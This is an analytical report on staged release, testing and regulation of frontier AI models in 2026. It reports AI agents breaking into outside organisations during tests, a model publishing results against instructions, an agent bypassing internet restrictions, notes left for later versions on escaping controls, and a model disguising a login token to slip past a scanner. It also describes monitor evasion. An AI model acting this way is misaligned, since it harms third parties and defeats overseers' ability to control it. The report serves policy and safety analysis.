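Customers outside these programmes got the same model with tighter limits. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also used filters and monitored accounts. Other monitors checked Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. If they flagged a task in ChatGPT or the Codex coding tool, the user might have to review the action before the task continued, while a flagged task run through another company's software stopped. OpenAI expected these measures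 to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, and planned to relax them as they became more accurate.

OpenAI opened these stages while AISI was still studying how often Astra attacked outside targets. In November, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-6.2 by product. TecAdmin reported that subscribers could use the new models in Codex and ChatGPT Work but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

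### Gemini 4 Argon

When Google announced Argon on September 30, 2026, it also said in what order others would get access. Google's own teams would join the vetted defenders who were using the version without cyber guardrails. Developers who pay for access and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would come next. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google was still adjusting the guardrails based on feedback from early testers. The company was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release.

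Members of the Fairwind programme had to restrict the model to approved teams and could not resell or share their access, Business Today reported. The security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw that earlier models had missed in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google did not say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

Google opened Argon to paying customers 13 days later, on October 13. Chief executive Sundar Pichai's announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026), listed businesses, developers and subscribers to two plans. Subscribers to the cheaper plan could use Argon in the Gemini app and Google Search but not in the coding tool Antigravity. The same day, Google said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, according to CNA.

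Between the two dates, Google strengthened the safeguards for the public version. It wrote in the model card that the results of its testers' attacks "satisfied required launch thresholds". Mowshowitz did not find this wording reassuring. A reader who doesn't know the thresholds can't judge how hard they were to meet.

Google apparently never released Argon to everyone. It replaced the model in the Gemini app with a newer one, Neon, on November 18, just 36 days after opening Argon to customers. TecAdmin reported that the only Gemini 4 model on the free tier of Google's developer service was the cheaper Hydrogen. When developers replace models this quickly, they may have to judge a new model partly on how people used its predecessor.

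### What a trouble-free stage proves

Suppose a developer lets partners use a model for 10,000 sessions and sees no harm. If the true chance of harm in each session is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

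If the partner stage produces no harmful events in *n* sessions, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful events is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean sessions, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If the model then handles 100 million sessions a day, the partner-stage result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 harmful events a day.

To show with the same confidence that the model would cause less than one harmful event a day, the developer would need 300 million sessions without a harmful event. That is three days of full public use, so the developer could not realistically collect this evidence before releasing the model.

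The formula also gives a rough limit on the size of the next stage. After *n* clean sessions, a stage of *m* sessions could be expected to produce up to about 3*m*/*n* harmful events. A developer that could tolerate 30 rude answers could therefore run 10*n* sessions in the next stage. One that could not tolerate even one harmful event should run no more than *n*/3. At that rate, a developer starting from 10,000 clean sessions would need more than 30 stages to reach 100 million.

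No company releases a model that slowly. A partner stage that reveals no problems can support a wide release as far as common and minor faults are concerned. For a harm that must not happen even once, such as help with a biological weapon, the developer has to rely on tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack.

### Why the real risk can be higher

The calculation assumes that sessions are independent. Fifty partners with 200 sessions each run 10,000 sessions in total, but if a fault depends on how an organisation has set up the model, the developer has tested only 50 set-ups. The limit is then 3/50, or 6% of set-ups.

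Early users also differ from later ones. Vetted partners, such as security teams, rarely try to commit fraud, so the partner stage may include no sessions from people with bad intentions. If one public session in 10,000 comes from such a person, a service with 100 million daily sessions has 10,000 such sessions every day.

Some attacks don't need a malicious user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Attackers have more reason to write such emails once a system has millions of users.

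An attacker who discovers a jailbreak during a limited preview may also keep it secret until the model is available to more people and connected to more valuable systems, so two weeks without a known attack don't rule out a later one. Anthropic said in June that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Finally, a developer may not notice a harm. For example, fraud victims seldom know which model wrote the message. If monitors catch only a share *d* of harmful events, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*). If they catch one event in ten, a developer could detect no harm in 10,000 sessions and still have as many as 300,000 harmful events a day at full scale.

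### Monitoring and stopping rules

Monitoring reduces these uncertainties if it covers an AI agent's actions as well as the outcome. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring how often an agent breaks its constraints and whether its logs are complete. Broken constraints are more common than harm, so they provide evidence sooner. If agents made 100 blocked attempts for every harmful action that succeeded, then 10,000 sessions without a blocked attempt would suggest a harm rate below about 3 in a million sessions. That estimate depends on the assumed ratio, which may change when attackers learn how to avoid the block.

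Developers also need records to investigate problems they missed at first. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that some customers disliked the policy. If the company deletes the records after 30 days, a harm discovered two months later would be harder to trace.

Monitors can also miss deliberate evasion, as OpenAI found when it told Astra to get past them. A lack of alerts is therefore weaker evidence that there are no problems, even if the model never evades monitors unprompted.

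A stopping rule commits the developer in advance to pause the release if certain evidence appears. It should define the event, the number of events that triggers a pause, and who can restart the release. Suppose a developer decides to pause if it sees three or more serious incidents in the first 10,000 sessions. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 sessions, the rule will trigger a pause 99.7% of the time. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, it will trigger one about 8% of the time. The developer can adjust the number according to whether a missed danger or a needless pause would be worse.

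Without such a rule, people who want to launch can find a reason to excuse each incident. OpenAI published no such rule in *Path to Astra*, and neither did Anthropic when it expanded Project Glasswing, though either company may have one internally.

Even a good rule for moving to the next stage works only if the fault appears before that stage begins. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers immediately, but misuse of an AI model may take months to discover.

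### Accidents before release

Staged release is based on the assumption that the first stage is the safest, because only the developer's own people use the model. In 2026 that assumption proved wrong at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, during a test of hacking ability. They ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and on a stronger model that OpenAI had not released, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

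OpenAI had disclosed another incident the day before it announced its role in the attack. An unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The company took the model out of in-house use, improved its safeguards and let staff use it again. Transformer noted that the public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed Australian government websites and systems without authorisation in June, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC.

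Anthropic reported similar failures on July 30. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

Both companies then stopped some of their work:

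- After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.
- Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
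- In late September OpenAI paused further training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. An agent had got past limits on internet access during a training run on September 20, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on standards for controlling AI, compared such accidents to a new aircraft crashing into bystanders during a test flight. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and no limit on customer access could have protected it.

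The early stages can be dangerous because they combine the newest model with the weakest safeguards. Researchers remove refusals and filters to find out what a model can do. After the attack, OpenAI ran tests that suggested its production safeguards at the time would have prevented it. If so, customers were using a better-protected system than the company's own testers. Testing with weaker safeguards is sometimes unavoidable, but the test environment then has to prevent the harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented.

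In-house use has other risks that a customer trial wouldn't reveal. An employee could misuse an unrestricted version, or an outsider could steal it. Developers also use models to write the code for building and testing later models. Transformer describes how a model could hide inconvenient results or make small changes to experiments, and says such changes would be hard to spot in research where nobody knows the right answer yet. It also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions. The notes are a reason to check what one version can pass on to the next, although they don't prove that a later model would have followed them.

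In-house use therefore needs its own stages. A developer could start with a few staff, no internet access and close monitoring, and give the model access to more systems only after reviewing its behaviour. OpenAI took a step in this direction by requiring tests and a restricted first period for Astra. Treating a test without safeguards as a dangerous experiment is another step.

### Do the stages become a formality?

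A company under pressure to launch may go through the stages without seriously considering whether to stop. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered launch of OpenAI's Astra model frustrated users, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. OpenAI had already told paying customers to expect the model within days, before the first organisations to get access could have produced much evidence.

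Competitors and investors add to the pressure. CNA described Argon's release as an attempt to regain ground after months of delays. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* mocked Anthropic for widening access to a supposedly dangerous model just after announcing plans to go public. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days.

Google left 13 days between the partner and customer stages for Argon, and another 13 for its next model, Carbon. This may be a coincidence, or the planned checks may take that long. It could also mean that the company fixed the dates first.

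Mowshowitz criticises the companies for collecting many test results and then judging them subjectively, without saying what result would have changed the decision. He thinks most of the decisions have been reasonable so far. But a method that depends on the judgement of people who want to launch becomes less reliable as the pressure on them grows.

Developers do sometimes stop, so the objection is too strong if it means that they never do. OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at considerable cost, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while competitors were catching up. These decisions followed in-house tests, accidents or worries about a model's abilities. No developer in the three rollouts announced that it was delaying the next stage because of what partners had found. Partners may have prompted changes to the safeguards, as Google said they did, but there is no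 publicly known case of a developer refusing to go on after a partner stage.

Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told reporters that he welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but that independent regulators should verify such judgements. A developer could make verification easier by publishing, on the day it gives partners access, which evaluation results would lead it to delay access for everyone else.

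## What must be finished before release under laws and company rules?

The European Union has the strictest release rules now in use. Companies that sign its Code of Practice commit to finishing a full risk assessment before putting one of the most advanced AI models on the EU market, but they don't need a regulator's approval. California requires developers to publish a report by release day but lets them choose their own tests. The US government invites developers to share new models early, and a bill in Congress would make that compulsory.

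| Rule | Status | Needed before release | What may follow | Who checks | If a deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Full risk assessment and a decision that the risk is acceptable | The full report, up to 15 business days late under certain conditions | The EU's AI Office | The Commission can investigate and fine the company under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A published report, which may appear on release day | Incident reports, usually within 15 days | State emergency office and attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
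| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Nothing compulsory | Everything | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Nothing |
| American AI Security Act | In committee on November 17, 2026 | NSA review of 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Further reviews after substantial changes | The NSA | The developer may release the model |

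### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

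The release rules are in the safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must complete a full assessment before placing a model on the market. The signatory must identify the serious risks, analyse each with tests and other evidence, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

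Every assessment must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, so companies have less freedom to choose an easy plan. For example, OpenAI's framework leaves out manipulation, but as a signatory OpenAI must assess that risk for the models it sells in Europe.

Measure 4.1 requires companies to include a safety margin in the decision, in case their tests missed some of the model's ability, the model improves after testing, or someone gets around its safeguards. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 44%. If better tools have typically added eight points to such scores after release, the developer should treat the model as if it had scored 52% and add the safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two companies could reach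 different decisions from the same result.

If a risk remains unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the company from going ahead. The company must then hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary.

An appendix to the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and test methods. Companies must also give outside evaluators adequate time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have covered the same risk for longer. But OpenAI would struggle to present three days as the normal period.

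Evaluators must test a model with tools and supporting software like those its users will have. If a company plans to sell a version that makes many attempts at once, as GPT-5.4 Pro probably did, it cannot rely on tests of single attempts unless it has good reason to think the extra attempts make no difference.

### Exceptions to outside testing

Signatories must normally have both their own staff and independent evaluators test the model. They can skip the independent testing if they search early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but a company that defines "qualified" strictly could use it often.

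A second exception covers models that are no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed. The new model's scores on general and risk-specific benchmarks must be no higher than the old model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. OpenAI used a looser version of this argument for GPT-4.1. Under the Code, a less capable model that was easier to jailbreak might not qualify.

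### Staged access counts as a safeguard

Measure 5.1 lists staged access among the safeguards a company can use. Examples include limiting a model to vetted users, widening access based on monitoring results, and initially withholding the weights. A company can therefore argue that a model is safe enough to release to 50 security firms before it is safe enough to release to everyone.

Releasing a model in stages doesn't postpone the first assessment. The AI Act's definition of making a model available includes supplying it free of charge as part of a business, so a preview for selected European companies would probably count. Google began giving partners Gemini 4 Carbon while it was still assessing the model's protections against misuse. If any of those partners were in the EU, Google would have needed to finish an assessment covering that limited group before giving them access. It could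 then have used the partner stage to gather evidence for a wider release.

A company must update its assessment if a change in how people use the model seriously weakens the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Opening the model to the public could do this if those reasons depended on vetting every user.

### How late a report can be

Signatories must write a Model Report before release and give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, access to it by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.7 lets a company deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and an account of how the company decided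 to go ahead.

The company can't write an honest interim report without first assessing the risks, so the extra time is for finishing the document. Fifteen business days is three weeks, so Google's public model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared 22 days after the model, would have missed such a deadline by one day.

The report to the AI Office is confidential. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, so a company could follow the Code and still give the public little information on release day.

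Measure 7.6 requires a company to update the report when it has reason to believe that further training, new tools, more computing time or a serious incident has materially undermined its case for release. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

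The Code sets short deadlines for reporting incidents. Once a company learns that its model contributed to one, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office receives the reports but doesn't approve models in advance. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a company, evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

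How well this works depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a long technical report. With too few, it would have to trust most of the reports it received. The independent specialists who led the drafting of the safety chapter said in 2025 that the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people. They had written the rules with about 5 to 15 companies in mind and warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

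CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might indicate which norms will shape expectations elsewhere. American legislators have so far focused more on disclosure.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies mainly to large frontier developers, those that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

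These are duties to publish. The law doesn't require every model to undergo a specific test or set a score that would block a release, so a developer with an undemanding framework could in principle comply by doing very little and describing it truthfully.

SB 53 creates an indirect duty to test, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised a biological evaluation before every major release and skipped one, California's attorney general could sue. The company could avoid this by changing the framework first. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might not learn about the change until after the release.

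Large developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue in the billions, but a court case would be embarrassing and could reveal internal test records.

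New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it doesn't cover releases in 2025 and 2026. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, though developers get only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which could give New York more expertise to check their claims.

Congress may override parts of these laws. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of nearly 270 pages. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models but let them regulate deployed models. A report due on release day is close to the boundary between development and deployment. The law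 firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* warns that the ban could cover several existing state laws on developers. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

The same draft would give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a firm legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, but the center's guidelines would remain voluntary. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced part of the draft as a bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a developer had run the tests in its framework, which readers of a published report can't do.

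### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The head of the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

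Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which happens well before a public launch. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. The order also bars using this section to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline. A developer does not break any rule by staying out of the framework or by releasing a model before the government has finished testing it.

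The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that important developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. Collecting sensitive details about many models in government systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

The order's emphasis on cybersecurity leaves other gaps. A model that was poor at hacking might never count as covered, even if it misled its users or could help someone make a biological weapon.

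The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time, but the centres it names already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends public criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable.

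The government can still act after a release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance and future policy. Developers may be more willing to share a model early if they think doing so makes a sudden suspension less likely, or less willing if they fear officials will use what they learn against them.

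### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants to require government reviews. He announced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026, and introduced it with Republican Mike Lawler on November 10. He said its purpose was to deploy AI safely without stopping innovation, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

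According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, and would need a new review after any substantial change to the model.

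If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill was with two House committees on November 17. If it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The time limits are long compared with the time between some releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and a 60-day review would have taken up most of that interval. Developers could run some of their own tests during the review, but a company that updates its models often might always have one under review, depending on what counts as a substantial change.

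### Which way should the default run?

Letting a developer go ahead with a release when the government is late protects the developer from an agency that is slow, understaffed or under political pressure to delay a particular company. It also gives officials a reason to finish on time, because they lose influence over the release otherwise.

The weakness is that models would be released without a completed review when the agency was busiest. If the NSA had had only enough staff to review two of November 2026's three flagship releases properly in the time allowed, the third could have gone on sale without a completed review. A developer might also be tempted to answer the agency's questions slowly. Congress could reduce that temptation by starting the 30-day review period only when the developer's files are complete.

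Blocking release until the government answers would prevent this but could leave a harmless model waiting for months. Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on what the unfinished work might find:

*qH* > *dW*

Here *q* is the chance that the remaining review would find and prevent a serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *d* is the number of extra days and *W* is the cost of each day's delay. If there is a 2% chance of preventing $10 billion in damage, finishing the review is worth $200 million on average. If each day's delay costs $10 million, a hold of up to 20 days would be worthwhile.

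Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the reason for a delay helps in estimating them. If reviewers are late because they have seen something alarming and need to repeat a test, *q* is much higher than if they haven't opened the file, but a single default treats both cases the same way.

American drug law sets different defaults for testing a drug and selling it. A company may begin a small, closely watched trial of a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects. It can't sell the drug to the public until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its own target date.

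A similar rule would suit AI better than the one in the bill. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could give the model to vetted partners but would have to wait a further fixed period before a public launch. Downloadable weights should wait for a completed review because nobody can recall them. For hosted models, the wait should be fixed because an agency that could delay them indefinitely would, in effect, have a licensing power.

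### Access for government testers

Every government review depends on what the developer hands over. A tester who can use only the public version may learn how well its filters work but not what the model could do without them.

Before the executive order, voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to examine the companies' major new models both before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

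The UK AI Security Institute has tested more models than most government bodies, including pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, but it has no legal right to access them. The specialists who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter praised the institute for recruiting experts successfully but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. If a developer refuses access, offers it too late or withholds the version without safeguards, the institute can complain or wait for the public release, but it can't delay the launch.

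A developer can also choose a more agreeable evaluator. The Code's rules on outside testing don't prevent this, because a company can satisfy them by using another qualified group instead of the British institute.

The Code gives independent evaluators somewhat better protection after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. A company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, but it must publish those criteria.

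Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further by embedding outside evaluators in their companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "ongoing, employee-like access" with desks, badges and company laptops. Embedded evaluators could see tests as they happen and notice if someone cut one short. They would still depend on the company for access, and neither company has promised them the power to stop a release.

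Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a good argument when tests involve classified information about weapons, but it is less convincing for deception or harm to users in distress, which private researchers can study without secret material.

### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have frameworks that link dangerous abilities to safeguards, but differ in what they promise to do and when.

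OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models that the company plans to release, and new features that make an earlier assessment out of date. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI discloses the change publicly and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

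Since adopting the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied heavily on Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. These reports can cover risks from in-house use that a system card published on release day might miss, but the company may release a new model between reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

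The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework ties the main review to capability. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels, Google reviews the case for its safety before an external launch and, for some risks, before using the model widely in-house. This review depends heavily on whether earlier tests correctly show that the model has reached the level.

All three companies make the final decision themselves, whatever outside evaluators advise. Their exceptions for competition weaken the rules when developers are most likely to need them. The exceptions are still understandable, since a pause by one careful developer might send customers to a less careful one.

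Since all three companies signed the EU Code, they can't rely on their own exceptions alone when they release a model in Europe. Each must have an approved framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and send the AI Office an unredacted copy. If a company changes the framework, it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, each company must also review whether it followed its own rules and record any breaches. Under the Code, a competitor's decision to release a dangerous model doesn't by itself make a company's own model acceptable.

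## When is it better to release before testing ends?

Releasing a model before its tests end is better when people gain more from having it sooner than they would probably lose to flaws the remaining tests could have caught. That is often true if the developer can correct any flaw quickly and completely, but rarely if one failure could do lasting damage.

### The case for early release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, studies how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company argues that this teaches it about misuse, gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI. It writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it expects AI to improve in a series of steps rather than one sudden leap, so lessons from one model should help with the next.

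OpenAI bases this view partly on experience. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but warned in *Our approach to AI safety* that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". After two years of selling access to earlier models, it reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a stronger example. The model that posted its benchmark results on GitHub was built to work alone for long periods. During staff trials, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. In one task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while its program was running, which kept the whole token hidden from the scanner. OpenAI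 built new tests from such incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

This example supports limited release more than general release. OpenAI learned about the problem through monitored use by its own staff, without involving customers. It also admitted that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss such failures, so longer tests might have caught some of them.

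Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's models would differ so little (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network supports his doubt, because OpenAI would have learned little about what Astra could do there from watching customers use Sol.

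Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the company described its caution over GPT-2. He thought it was setting up a burden of proof that requires "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people can act. Such a rule would most favour releasing the least-tested models, because tests that haven't been run can't provide evidence of danger.

Delaying a release also delays its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If new models speed up medical research, a month's delay could lead to more deaths. But customers can keep using the old model while they wait, so they only miss the new model's improvements. Medical researchers could also get access before the public, as cyber defenders already do. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AI's potential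 is too great for society to stop developing it forever, but this argument doesn't apply to three more weeks of tests.

Security teams have a good claim to early access, since attackers will eventually have strong models too. But only a restricted programme such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives them a head start. A public release gives attackers the model on the same day, though it also helps the many defenders whom restricted programmes leave out.

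Some developers and politicians also argue that waiting is pointless because a rival will release a similar model anyway. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". CBS News reported a related argument that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States.

The argument about rivals is fairly strong for misuse. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, delaying a release protects few people. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's release doesn't make a developer's own agent less likely to attack the wrong target.

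Delaying a release also doesn't have to delay research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that delays a release would still lose sales, which help pay for its research.

AI companies sometimes wait despite competition. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025, during what Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* called "a brutal AI arms race". In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had released two new models that same month, so it could keep selling those while it slowed development.

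### The case against early release

A model's flaws may harm people who never agreed to use it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do it. The claim about other industries is too strong, since the FDA approves some drugs before the evidence is complete, though patients can refuse to take them.

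A developer can't ask everyone for permission, so a public body could decide on everyone's behalf. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In June 2026 Amodei cited the same agency as an example to follow when he called for compulsory tests before release, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model.

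Some harms cannot be undone. A long-running OpenAI model posted on GitHub a faster way to train a small model. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but competitors on a benchmark for this task had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, but stolen passwords could have spread just as easily.

A product with users is also hard to withdraw, often for commercial rather than technical reasons. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, customers demanded it back. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company that puts products ahead of safety may keep finding reasons not to withdraw a flawed model.

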